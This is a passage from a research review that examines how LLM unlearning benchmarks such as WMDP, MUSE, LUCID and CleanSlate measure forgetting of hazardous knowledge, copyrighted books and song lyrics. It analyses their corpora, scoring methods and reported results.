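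On the Zephyr-7B model, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cyber questions, where random guessing would score 25%. MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. If these scores are taken at face value, the model lost most of the hazardous knowledge and almost nothing else.

### Whether the corpora teach what the questions test

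In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked the link between the forget corpus and the questions by matching words. They took the words of seven or more characters from each correct answer, dropped the common ones, and searched the corpus for the rest. At least one of these words appeared in the corpus for 92.9% of the biology questions, but only 46.1% of the cyber questions.

Even these figures overstate how much of the question material the corpora cover. Hu and colleagues read the first five cyber matches, and in four of them the corpus used the matching word in an unrelated context. In one of these, "special" in the answer matched "specially" in the corpus. In the fifth, the corpus showed how to use a command, but in a different setting from the one in the question. They estimate from this that the corpus covers about 10–15% of the cyber questions. They did not do the same check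 for biology.

The estimate is very imprecise. One fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, but with a sample of five, the share of matches that are real could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 70%. The word match can also miss real overlap, because an answer made up of short words, acronyms or numbers can never match. The authors also have some stake in a low figure. Their method, SHRED, lowers the probability of only the most informative words in the forget data. It reduced the cyber score by only three to five points, which they attribute to the mismatch.

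Still, the way Li and colleagues built the two corpora makes the difference believable. The biology questions came from the papers in the biology corpus, while the cyber passages came from a keyword search. About 600 of the 1,987 cyber questions involve reviewing functions or dissecting network packets. For these, the model has to work out what the supplied code or data does, and no document in a corpus is likely to contain that answer.

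If the estimate is roughly right, RMU must be doing more than removing what the corpus taught. Suppose the corpus teaches 15% of the cyber questions, and the model answered all of those correctly before unlearning and guessed at them afterwards. Its overall score would then fall by $0.15\times(100-25)\approx 11$ points, whereas RMU lowered Zephyr's score by 15.8. If the model had been no better at those questions than at the others, the expected drop would be even smaller, at less than 3 points.

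Li and colleagues wanted unlearning to reach this far beyond the forget set for hazardous knowledge, though it would be a fault for a privacy request. But a model that has lost a field's knowledge can get the same score as one that merely stops working when the field comes up. One of their experiments suggests the second. They applied RMU to Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned it on the cyber forget corpus, and its accuracy on the cyber questions recovered. The corpus contains few of the answers, so the model is unlikely to have relearned them all from it, and much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

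This inference depends on the loose 10–15% estimate, and the experiment used the first release of both the benchmark and the method. There is also some evidence against the inference. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. On the RMU models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. But the researchers also suggest that RMU, which they applied to just three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

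### Whether the questions track the real hazard

While building WMDP, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. If the published questions are a good proxy for the withheld ones, unlearning should affect both sets about equally. Li and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B before and after RMU, and each time the model's accuracy was similar on the two sets.

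This is useful evidence that RMU's effect extends to more dangerous material than WMDP contains. But it covers only one model, one method and one field, and with 122 questions the sampling error alone is about eight points in either direction. More importantly, the withheld questions were produced by the same process as the published ones, with the same format and threat models. The check compares more sensitive exam questions with less sensitive ones, and does not show how performance on either relates to what a person could do with the model's help.

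Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a workable plan. They add that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model could answer some from memory without understanding them. Unlearning that erased only the memorised sentences would lower the score more than the danger. To avoid this problem, they suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training ended.

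### Low scores that overstate the forgetting

To score a multiple-choice question, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next output. The most probable letter counts as the answer, even if the model is unlikely to write any of the four.

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this score with what models write. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biology questions. In one example, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both picked a wrong letter, which counts as successful forgetting. When allowed to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced a sentence fragment unrelated to the question. NPO had pushed the scores of all four letters close to zero and made them nearly equal, so picking the highest was little better than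 choosing at random, while RMU had mostly changed the order of the scores.

Accuracy on the WMDP questions was nearly the same after NPO (28%) and RMU (27%). Fan and colleagues found that the two methods differed a good deal in how often the model's written output contained the right answer, and that NPO did much more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions and solve maths problems. MMLU would have shown some of this difference, since NPO scored 46% there and RMU 60%.

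Their test of written answers still lists the four options in the prompt and includes two worked examples of choosing one. A second model then judges whether each output implies the correct answer. This test can detect a model that has stopped producing sensible text, but it cannot establish what a model would tell someone who asked for help without listing possible answers.

A method can also get a low score by detecting the test questions. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO) trains a classifier to tell forget questions from retain questions and scrambles the model's input when the classifier flags a forget question. Its paper reported the best results to date on WMDP and other benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier had been trained on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget corpus. The standard testing software puts a topic line above every question, and many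 MMLU topics contain the word "college", such as "college biology", while the WMDP topics do not. The classifier had learned to look for that word. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 37%, worse than chance, when the topic line was removed.

Their account may be slightly incomplete, because the virology and computer security headers do not contain "college" either. The classifier may also have picked up on other topic names, but in both cases it relied on the header rather than the question. Thaker and colleagues examined the first version of the ECO paper, so a later version may have fixed this.

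They then built a fairer classifier of the same kind, a single linear layer on top of Llama-2-7B. When trained on WMDP's corpora, it sorted the questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look little like exam questions. So they trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. The table compares the result with RMU (accuracy in %).

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | College biology | Virology | Computer security | All MMLU |
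|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Linear classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 54.1 |

The classifier roughly equals RMU on the biology questions and lowers virology and computer security scores far less, but it is much weaker on the cyber questions and lowers the overall MMLU score more. The comparison is slightly uneven because the RMU figures cover all the questions, while the classifier's cover only the held-out half. The classifier also needed examples of the test questions, which RMU did not. Like the name search on TOFU, the classifier is only a filter, so a model can score about 31% on the biology questions without having forgotten anything.

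### Scores that understate the forgetting

Multiple-choice scoring puts methods that teach a model to refuse at a disadvantage, because a model that would decline to answer can still rank the right letter highest and has no chance to decline. Fan and colleagues tested several such methods, including a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that trains the model to prefer a refusal to the real answer. These methods looked much weaker than the rest on WMDP's usual multiple-choice score. When Fan and colleagues scored written answers, the refusal methods' results varied more, and DPO did best among them. The usual score underrates a method meant to suppress an output, but if the aim was to remove knowledge, it correctly indicates that the knowledge is still there.

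Using 25% accuracy as the floor is another source of error. WMDP has no reference model retrained without the hazardous data, so evaluators treat random guessing as complete ignorance. But a model that has never read about a hazard may still rule out an option or two from general science, or notice that one is worded more carefully than the others. After RMU, the three models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 30.7% and 34.0% on biology. The extra six to nine points could be leftover hazardous knowledge or good guessing. If it is guessing, those models have already forgotten as much as they should, and a method that pushes them down to 25% is damaging something other than hazardous knowledge.

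The cyber questions also mostly test knowledge that the cyber corpus doesn't contain, so a method that removes only what is in the corpus will barely lower the cyber score, however well it works. This may be what happened to SHRED. Hu and colleagues reasonably decided that WMDP was outside their method's scope, but that means the benchmark favours blunt methods over precise ones in cybersecurity. The cyber score also leaves little room to tell methods apart, since Zephyr starts only 19 points above chance.

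### Virology at chance level

RMU's worst retention result is in virology, where MMLU accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on Zephyr-7B, from 57.2% to 22.3% on Yi-34B, and from 50.0% to 34.3% on Mixtral-8x7B. Accuracy in college biology fell by no more than five points on any of the three models. The damage is hard to see in an overall MMLU score because virology is only one of 57 subjects.

One could argue that this is correct removal, and that a method that left knowledge of virology intact would be suspect. Of the 1,273 biology questions, 689 are about dual-use virology, enhanced pandemic pathogens or research on viral vectors, and Li and colleagues list expert-level virology among the things to remove. Thaker and colleagues make the general point that effective unlearning should lower the retain score if retain questions depend on the forget data.

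But this explanation does not account for a fall all the way to chance. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and a model trained without the papers in the forget corpus would still have learned about viruses from textbooks and encyclopaedia articles, so it should score far above 25%. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that RMU removes too much. The linear classifier kept virology at 49.4%, so the two sets of questions are distinguishable, although the classifier may have relied more on style than on content. RMU's retain data were general Wikipedia text, which did not help it make this distinction. RMU also seems to respond to more than dangerous content, since a virus's name among the wrong options is enough to disrupt the model's answers to harmless questions.

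Most of the loss is therefore probably collateral damage. The amount is hard to estimate without a retrained reference model, and harder still because WMDP does not define the boundary between the virology to forget and the virology to keep.

### Textbooks written by a language model

Paying experts to curate forget data is expensive, and WMDP covers only three fields. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tried to replace the expert corpora with text that a language model wrote given only the name of a field. They had GPT-4o-mini list ten subfields, then write twenty bullet points on each subfield for each of four audiences, from elementary school to PhD. The model then wrote five short textbook chapters on each of the 800 bullet points. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget training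 data.

They compared this textbook with the official WMDP corpus and with two cheaper alternatives. One was a set of passages that GPT-4o-mini had picked out of large web datasets as relevant, and the other a list of key facts it wrote when given a keyword. WikiText was the retain set throughout. Besides RMU they used representation rerouting (RR), which turns the activations for forget data away from their original direction, and erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains the model to answer as a novice in the field would. Their overall score is

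$$U=-\tfrac12 S_f+\tfrac12 S_r,$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the WMDP questions and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Higher is better. The table gives $U$ for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, averaged over the three best settings for each combination.

| Field and model | Method | Official corpus | Textbook | Filtered web text | Keyword facts |
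|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral | RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 13.7 |
| | RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 11.1 | 19.2 |
| | ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Biology, Llama-3 | RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| | RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Cyber, Mistral | RMU | 19.7 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 22.1 |
| | RR | 2.0 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 18.7 |
| | ELM | 13.9 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
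| Cyber, Llama-3 | RMU | 18.1 | 17.3 | −6.9 | 4.1 |
| | RR | 22.9 | 22.6 | 15.7 | 18.2 |
| | ELM | 13.5 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the textbook as comparable to the official expert corpus, which is fair for cybersecurity but somewhat overstated for biology. The official corpus scores higher in nine of the twelve rows. In biology, it averages 22.4 and the textbook 17.8. In cybersecurity, the textbook leads 17.3 to 15.0, but only because of one row, RR on Mistral. This fits the difference in word overlap that Hu and colleagues found. The official biology corpus includes the papers behind the questions, which gives it an advantage that a generated textbook cannot have and that the official cybersecurity corpus lacks.

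The best method also changes with the forget set. Replacing the official corpus with the textbook changes the winner in three of the four combinations of field and model. In two of those three, the winner with the textbook leads by only about one point, which may be noise, but some methods' scores change a lot. On Mistral, RR with the official cyber corpus reduced accuracy on school maths from 50.2% to 3.7% and came last. With the textbook it kept 47.7% and came first. On Llama-3, RMU with the official biology corpus lowered accuracy on the questions from 71.0% to 27.8% and came first. With the textbook it lowered accuracy only to 49.2%. The model, questions and retain set were the same in each comparison, so a researcher with only one of these corpora would have judged the method differently from a researcher with only the other.

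Experts can also choose a poor forget set, which can make a reasonable method look destructive. Zhu and colleagues tried CTFTime, a cybersecurity forget set that another team had scraped and filtered by length or keyword. With RMU on Mistral, it lowered accuracy on the cyber questions to 27.0%, close to chance, but maths accuracy fell to 4.5%, compared with over 48% when they used the official corpus or the textbook.

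The scoring formula also distorts the comparison, because it gives higher scores for lower accuracy even below the 25% expected from guessing. On Mistral, RMU with keyword facts has the highest cyber score, 22.1. Most of its lead over the official corpus comes from an accuracy of 23.0% on the questions instead of 24.4%. Both are slightly worse than guessing, so the difference doesn't show how much the model forgot. The researchers also used accuracy on the WMDP questions to choose the settings, so the results in every column are somewhat optimistic.

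Zhu and colleagues credit the textbook's results to its variety. When they removed steps from the procedure, the text became more repetitive and unlearning got worse. The approach also worked for the Harry Potter novels, where unlearning with the generated textbook worked better than unlearning with excerpts from the books, as measured by questions about the story. However, a textbook's coverage is harder to control. WMDP tried to leave out defensive knowledge, but a prompt that says only "biosecurity" is likely to produce a lot of it, and a quarter of the bullet points are for elementary-school readers. A model should presumably keep much of that material.

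## Copyrighted books, news and songs as the forget set

A publisher can supply the exact words of a novel, and researchers can check whether a model still recites them, so copyrighted text seems an easier target for unlearning than hazardous knowledge. But other people quote those words in places the publisher does not control, and the facts in a famous book spread even more widely.

### Unlearning the Harry Potter novels

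In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter series. Their forget set combined 2.1 million tokens of the novels with a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them.

*Who's Harry Potter?* avoided gradient ascent because most of the words in a novel have little to do with its story. Penalising the model for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" would mostly damage its understanding of "my name is". Instead, the paper trained the model to predict what a model that had never read the books might write. GPT-4 supplied generic substitutes for about 1,500 names and phrases, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and the model's own predictions on the altered text became the training targets. A second copy of the model, trained further on the forget data, helped correct these targets. If that copy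 gave a word a higher probability than the original did, the word was probably specific to Harry Potter.

GPT-4 also wrote 300 test prompts from random passages of the books. Unlearning lowered the model's familiarity score on these prompts from 0.290 to 0.007, and its general benchmark scores by less than three points. But Eldan and Russinovich used no retain training data, and they warned that the method might also erase what the model had learned about the books from Wikipedia. They suggested teaching it that material again afterwards. Their retain tests covered general skills such as commonsense reasoning, so those tests would not have detected the loss.

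When asked for famous fictional schools, the unlearned model still listed Hogwarts, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that such remaining knowledge came from text outside their forget set, such as pages about merchandise and the theme park, but they could not check because they had no access to Llama's training data. Thaker and colleagues cite a later test in which the unlearned model accurately answered multiple-choice questions about the novels, although its training had targeted sentence completions. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily brought out facts about Harry Potter after an apparently successful attempt to unlearn them.

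Whether these remnants are failures depends on what unlearning was supposed to remove. A model retrained without the novels would still learn who Harry Potter is from reviews and encyclopaedia entries. Eldan and Russinovich had no such model, so they could not tell which knowledge came from the novels and which came from other text.

### MUSE's two kinds of retain set

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a retrained reference model practical by choosing base models that had not seen the target text. The News half of the benchmark pairs BBC articles from after August 2023 with Llama-2-7B, which is older than the articles. The Books half pairs the Harry Potter novels with ICLM-7B, whose pre-training data did not include them. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the forget and retain text together, and a reference copy on the retain text alone.

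| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | BBC articles (0.8 million tokens) | Harry Potter novels (1.1 million) |
| Retain text for testing | Other BBC articles (1.6 million) | Harry Potter FanWiki (0.5 million) |
| Retain text for training | Further BBC articles (1.6 million) | Further FanWiki text (0.2 million) |
| Holdout set | BBC articles that neither copy saw (2.0 million) | Harry Potter text that neither copy saw (0.6 million) |

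The holdout set is for a privacy test. If the forget text is noticeably more or less predictable to the unlearned model than similar text it was not trained on, an outsider could work out that the forget text was once in the training data. The Books holdout also comes from the novels, so the forget set covers only part of the series.

In News, Lee and colleagues split the articles at random, so a method has to remove some articles and keep others that share their style, range of subjects and often the same events. In Books, the retain set is a wiki about the novels' invented world, so a method has to remove the novelist's text but keep the wiki's account of the same characters and spells. This is closer to a copyright request, since copyright protects expression rather than ideas. It also makes the forget questions ambiguous, because a model can learn about the plot from the wiki.

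The table gives word-overlap scores on questions about each set. Of the two NPO versions in the table, one trains on the retain text, and the other uses a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's.

| Method | News forget | News retain | Books forget | Books retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
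| GradDiff | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| NPO, retain training | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 49.0 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Who's Harry Potter (simplified) | 21.2 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

NPO with retain training removes little knowledge on News and all of it on Books. The Who's Harry Potter method does the reverse. It stops the model reciting the novels it was designed for, but hardly affects the model's knowledge of them. This is partly because Lee and colleagues simplified the method. They used the further-trained copy of the model without the dictionary of substitutes, and Eldan and Russinovich had already found that the copy works poorly alone.

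The type of retain text is one of several possible reasons for the differences. The base models also differ, as does the amount of training, with GradDiff running for seven passes on News and one on Books. Lee and colleagues stopped a run once its score on the retain questions fell below the reference's, so the retain set also affected the amount of forgetting.

The questions also vary in quality. GPT-4 wrote them from excerpts and had to copy each answer word for word from the text. One of the paper's example retain questions asks which spell opens things. The official answer is "Portuguese", apparently because the excerpt described the spell as Portuguese for "open", so a model that named the spell would score zero.

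Some later benchmarks avoid famous books. *LUME* uses short synthetic novels because content from books such as the Harry Potter series may also appear on Wikipedia and social media. Others use real books but still fine-tune the model on them. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) chose five public-domain novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, and found that Llama-3.1-8B produced no exact matches to their text. They then trained the model on the full novels for twenty passes so that it would reproduce text they could try to suppress.

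### A much larger set of questions

MUSE tests knowledge of each corpus with only 100 questions. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, checked whether that was enough. They used a program to extract facts from the forget and retain text as triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School), and deleted every forget triple that also appeared in the retain text. A language model then wrote roughly four questions on each remaining fact. Their method, LUCID, produced 69,609 questions for News and 111,855 for Books.

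An answer counted as remembered if it contained every word of the reference answer or, by a looser test, if a second model judged that the two meant the same. By the looser test, the News model before unlearning remembered 23,605 items with LUCID's questions and 19 with MUSE's. For unlearned models, the counts with LUCID's questions were also about a thousand times higher or more. Much of the difference arises because LUCID has about 700 times as many News questions. As a share of the questions, remembered answers made up 7% for LUCID and 33% for MUSE by the strict test, and 34% and 19% by the looser test.

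MUSE's small sample seems to have made gradient ascent with a KL penalty look much more thorough on News than it was. After unlearning, the looser count fell from 19 to 3 (84%) on MUSE's questions, but only from 23,605 to 21,650 (8%) on LUCID's. By the strict test, the count fell 45% on MUSE's questions and 21% on LUCID's.

Jiang and colleagues did not report counts for the retrained reference, so it is unclear how much knowledge should have remained. In one of their examples, the unlearned model still retains the fact that Orkney became part of Scotland in 1472, which Llama-2 may well have learned before it was trained on any of the BBC articles. Their questions also contain errors. In a manual check, 76% of the facts extracted from News were accurate, compared with only 61% of those from Books, where 16% of the answers did not match the source text.

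The looser test also has a problem, as its judge probably accepted broken output as correct. On Books, NPO with retain training reduced the strict count on MUSE's questions from 25 to 0, but the looser count rose from 15 to 34. Unlearning is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of the novels.

### Facts that belong to both sets

Jiang and colleagues found that 31.7% of the facts they extracted from the News forget corpus, and 33.7% of those from the Books forget corpus, also occurred in the corresponding retain corpus. The overlap was similar even though News splits articles at random and Books separates novels from a wiki. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers matched only identical triples and would miss facts that the two texts expressed differently.

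MUSE's questions concentrate on this shared material. Of the Books facts they cover, 84% also occur in the wiki, and the figure for News is 47%. These percentages are rough because Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as covered whenever the questions mentioned both of the things it connects. Still, many questions meant to test forgetting in Books seem to require knowledge the model is supposed to keep.

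Jiang and colleagues also ran the audit on News with the shared facts left in, which raised the number of questions to 126,224. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, 10.5% of the answers counted as remembered under the strict test, compared with 5.3% when the shared facts were excluded. Subtracting one set of counts from the other gives about 17% for the questions about shared facts. A retrained model would have learned those facts from the retain articles, so counting them as failures makes unlearning look worse than it is. In one passage, the researchers describe this effect as overestimating unlearning, but their figures indicate an underestimate.

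MUSE's scores therefore contain two opposing errors. The small number of questions can hide material a method failed to remove, and the shared facts can make legitimate knowledge look like a failure to forget. The size of each error may vary between methods, so the errors could change the methods' ranking as well as their scores.

### A request that names a work

Eldan and Russinovich chose their own forget text, and MUSE comes with one. But a songwriter who complains to an AI company will name a song, and the company must decide which text to unlearn. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) call this step forget set curation, and the person or procedure that performs it a curator. They built CleanSlate, a benchmark for curation.

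A forget set containing only a song's official lyrics may leave out many other places where the model learned them. Jha and colleagues use the term "corpus footprint" for all the documents and passages that could support the model's ability to continue a work's text. They describe two ways a footprint forms.

Outward diffusion occurs when people copy and quote a work after its release. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file on GitHub, a *Baltimore Sun* report on a flash mob, a programming answer that uses them as filler text, a sandwich review, and a site that offers them as pickup lines. Jha and colleagues searched a training corpus of about 10 billion tokens for exact matches and found them in at least 147 documents. Runs of at least five words that also occur in the corpus cover 94.2% of the song's words, and runs of at least 25 cover 56.4%. Lyrics can spread quickly.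 Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on the last day of 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of it in runs of 50 words or more.

Inward diffusion happens when a new work contains language already in circulation. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" came out after the training corpus's cutoff date, but about 20% of its words fall in sequences of seven or more words that also appear in the corpus, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Idioms and stock phrases also produce such matches. A forget set built from every match for such a song will include unrelated text, and unlearning that text may damage the model's knowledge of the poem.

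An exact search misses paraphrases, translations and even copies that differ only in capitalisation, and it cannot identify which documents the model learned the lines from. Jha and colleagues found that models tend to recite the passages that occur most often in the corpus, such as choruses, but this is only a correlation. They also cite earlier work in which models completed passages word for word after researchers had removed every exact match from the training data.

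### When a passage counts as extractable

CleanSlate measures whether a model can recite a work, not what it knows about the work. Jha and colleagues slide a window along the text in steps of ten characters. Each window has a prefix $x$ of 100 characters, which they give to the model, and a suffix $z$ of the next 100. The model's probability of producing exactly that suffix is the product of its probabilities for each token:

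$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t}).$$

A window is extractable if $p_z\ge 0.001$, meaning the model produces the suffix at least once in a thousand attempts on average.

Suppose a suffix has 25 tokens, which is typical for 100 characters of English. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.76, then $p_z=0.76^{25}\approx0.00105$, and the window just qualifies. At 0.75 per token, $p_z\approx0.00075$, which is too low, so the model must be fairly sure of nearly every token. A single token can also change the result. With all 25 tokens at 0.95, $p_z$ is about 0.28. If unlearning lowers one of them to 0.003 and leaves the rest unchanged, $p_z$ falls to about 0.0009. The window then counts as suppressed, even though the model would still recite almost the whole line if someone supplied that token.

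A window can also be extractable without having been memorised. Two of the models gave high probabilities to parts of The Weeknd's "Drive", which came out after they were trained, because the chorus repeats itself and the prefix nearly contains the suffix.

This test is much more sensitive than an exact match on a long passage. Alshehyari and colleagues found no exact matches in Llama-3.1-8B for their five novels. Jha and colleagues tested the same model on different works and found 599 extractable windows in the 50 works of their forget set. They chose those 50 from works with at least 5% of their windows extractable, so the sample is not random.

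### The same forget set under three methods

CleanSlate contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts. Each request covers 50 works, or 38 for one model that could recite too few works. Jha and colleagues tested six models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also wrote 12,088 questions about the works' contents, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, because a model that stops reciting a book should still be able to answer questions about what happens in it.

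They compared four curators. Two used BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, one to search a sample of pre-training text and the other to search the smaller, later-stage training corpus described above. A third searched the smaller corpus for exact matches. The fourth, the evaluation-aware curator, returned all the windows from the requested works, including those used in the test. No real curator would have the test windows, but this one shows what happens when finding the text is not the obstacle.

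They applied three unlearning methods, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, to each forget set. UNDIAL takes a frozen copy of the model, lowers the copy's score for each correct token in the forget data, and trains the model to match the adjusted scores. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Suppression is the percentage fall in the number of extractable windows, and the last two columns are changes in percentage points.

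| Forget set | Method | Requested works suppressed | Other works suppressed | Questions about the works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pre-training text | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −2.3 | −12.7 |
| BM25, smaller corpus | SimNPO | 6.8% | 20.1% | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| | UNDIAL | 92.9% | 86.5% | −2.5 | −5.3 |
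| | RMU | 37.4% | 48.2% | −11.3 | −20.5 |
| Exact matches | SimNPO | 7.9% | 20.6% | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| | UNDIAL | 84.5% | 79.0% | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| | RMU | 34.8% | 44.3% | −7.3 | −17.6 |
| Test windows | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −9.6 | −5.1 |
| | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.2 | −5.9 |

The first three rows use identical forget sets for each model, yet suppression ranges from 10.5% to 98.2%. A researcher who tried only SimNPO would conclude that keyword search finds the wrong text, while UNDIAL alone would suggest that it finds nearly everything needed. A curator's score therefore means little unless we know which unlearning method used its forget set.

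Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. RMU's 32.8% is the average of 97.0% on Llama and roughly zero on the other two. Llama stopped reciting lyrics because RMU had damaged its general abilities, lowering its accuracy from 51% to about 2% on school maths and from 65% to zero on a set of reasoning tasks.

The comparison also treats the methods unequally. Jha and colleagues ran SimNPO for one pass with the forget loss at an eighth of the weight of the retain loss, and the other two for two passes with equal weights. They tried only one group of settings per method, so stronger settings for SimNPO or gentler ones for UNDIAL might have balanced forgetting and retention better. They repeated part of the experiment on two models with requests covering 100 works, and the damage to other works was similar.

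### Why other songs disappear too

No combination in the table comes close to removing only the requested works. When SimNPO trained on the test windows, suppression across all six models averaged 99.4% for the requested works and 86.3% for works nobody had asked to remove. The first figure is unsurprising, because the method was tested on the same windows it trained on. The second matters more, because it shows that training on the exact target text did not make the unlearning selective.

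Jha and colleagues suggest that removing one work weakens others because they depend on shared text in the training data. This probably explains part of the effect, but it seems insufficient to explain the result for songs. Suppression of works outside the request was 66.9% for books and 99.5% for songs. Songs share choruses and stock phrases, but 50 requests are unlikely to cover almost every memorable line in thousands of other songs. The model may instead have learned not to recite lyrics at all.

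The retain data would have done little to prevent this. For every curator, Jha and colleagues used 1,646 Wikipedia passages from WikiText. The update did not train the model to keep reciting other songs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a poor forget set from that of a poor retain set. Adding retain data closer to the forget set might help, but it may not be enough. Alshehyari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse requests for passages from the novels they studied and, in the same run, to answer factual questions about them. Copying almost vanished, but 58% of the model's factual answers became repetitive loops, compared with 10–14% for Mistral-7B.

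Whether the lost recitation is harmful depends on who is judging. Jha and colleagues count it as damage because no one requested it. A company worried about lawsuits might welcome a model that recites no songs, since most of the other songs are presumably under copyright too. For that company, UNDIAL with the first BM25 forget set is fairly close to a success because it suppressed nearly all the text requested for removal and the model lost little knowledge of the works, though its accuracy on a reading-comprehension test fell by 7.7 points. The same result would be bad for someone who wants the model to quote out-of-copyright books.

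The curators also produced forget sets of very different sizes, and a larger set means more updates when the number of passes is fixed. For Olmo-3-32B, the first BM25 curator returned 2,737 windows and the evaluation-aware curator returned 67,323, so some of the evaluation-aware curator's success could come from extra training. But size cannot explain all the differences, because a smaller set sometimes suppressed more text. For Llama under SimNPO, BM25 on the smaller corpus returned 6,350 windows and suppressed 16.7% of the requested text, while the other BM25 curator suppressed 28.9% with 2,901 windows. The 8,513 test windows suppressed all of it. Jha and colleagues also cite evidence that small parts of a benchmark's forget set can work as well as the whole.

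The results apply mainly to songs, since a typical request included only one or two books. They also cover only word-for-word copying, though copyright can extend further. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on question-answer pairs about historical Dutch literature and then applied NPO. Similarity to the originals, as scored by a language model, was much lower afterwards, but traces of the style remained. They do not treat these scores as findings of infringement, which legal experts would need to confirm.

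Scharrenberg and Sun also describe a Munich court's preliminary judgment in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. The court held that storing memorised lyrics in a model's weights is itself reproduction. On that view, a model that no longer recites a song could still infringe if the lyrics remain in its weights, and CleanSlate does not test whether they remain.

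## How well the model knows the items it is asked to forget

Most forget sets mix items the model has learned well with items it has barely learned. Even a single song is uneven in this way, because language models reproduce its most repeated lines more readily than the rest. Benchmarks usually report one average for the whole set, so a method that weakens every item a little can get the same score as one that removes the easy items and leaves the hard ones intact. Some forget sets also contain items the model never learned, and trying to remove those can do harm.

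### Facts the model saw more often

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts that occur more often in training are harder to unlearn. They invented 10,000 people and generated a short biography and six questions for each, covering details such as birthday, university and employer. They put half of the people in a retain group and split the rest about evenly into a high-count group, a low-count group and a utility group, which they used to measure side effects. During training, the biographies of the high-count group appeared ten times as often as the others, in varying wording.

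The researchers trained four small GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies and on questions about the retain group only. The models completed nearly every biography correctly and scored about 80% on questions about people in the other groups, so they had learned to extract facts from biographies.

Krishnan and colleagues used only question-answer pairs for unlearning. When they used one method, GradDiff (which they call gradient ascent), to make the smallest model forget employers, its score on the forget questions fell below 20% for both the high-count and the low-count group. They also gave the model the beginning of a biography and let it continue as far as the employer. On this test, the high-count group scored about 20 points higher than the low-count group, so anyone who looked only at the questions would wrongly conclude that frequency made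 no difference.

The frequent facts also survived better in the larger models, for other attributes and under SimNPO. Training the model to answer "I don't know" hardly affected the biographies, and completion stayed above 98% for both groups. Some of the apparent forgetting was a loss of skill. For people in the utility group, whom the model was not asked to forget, scores dropped by 25% on questions and by 10% on biographies.

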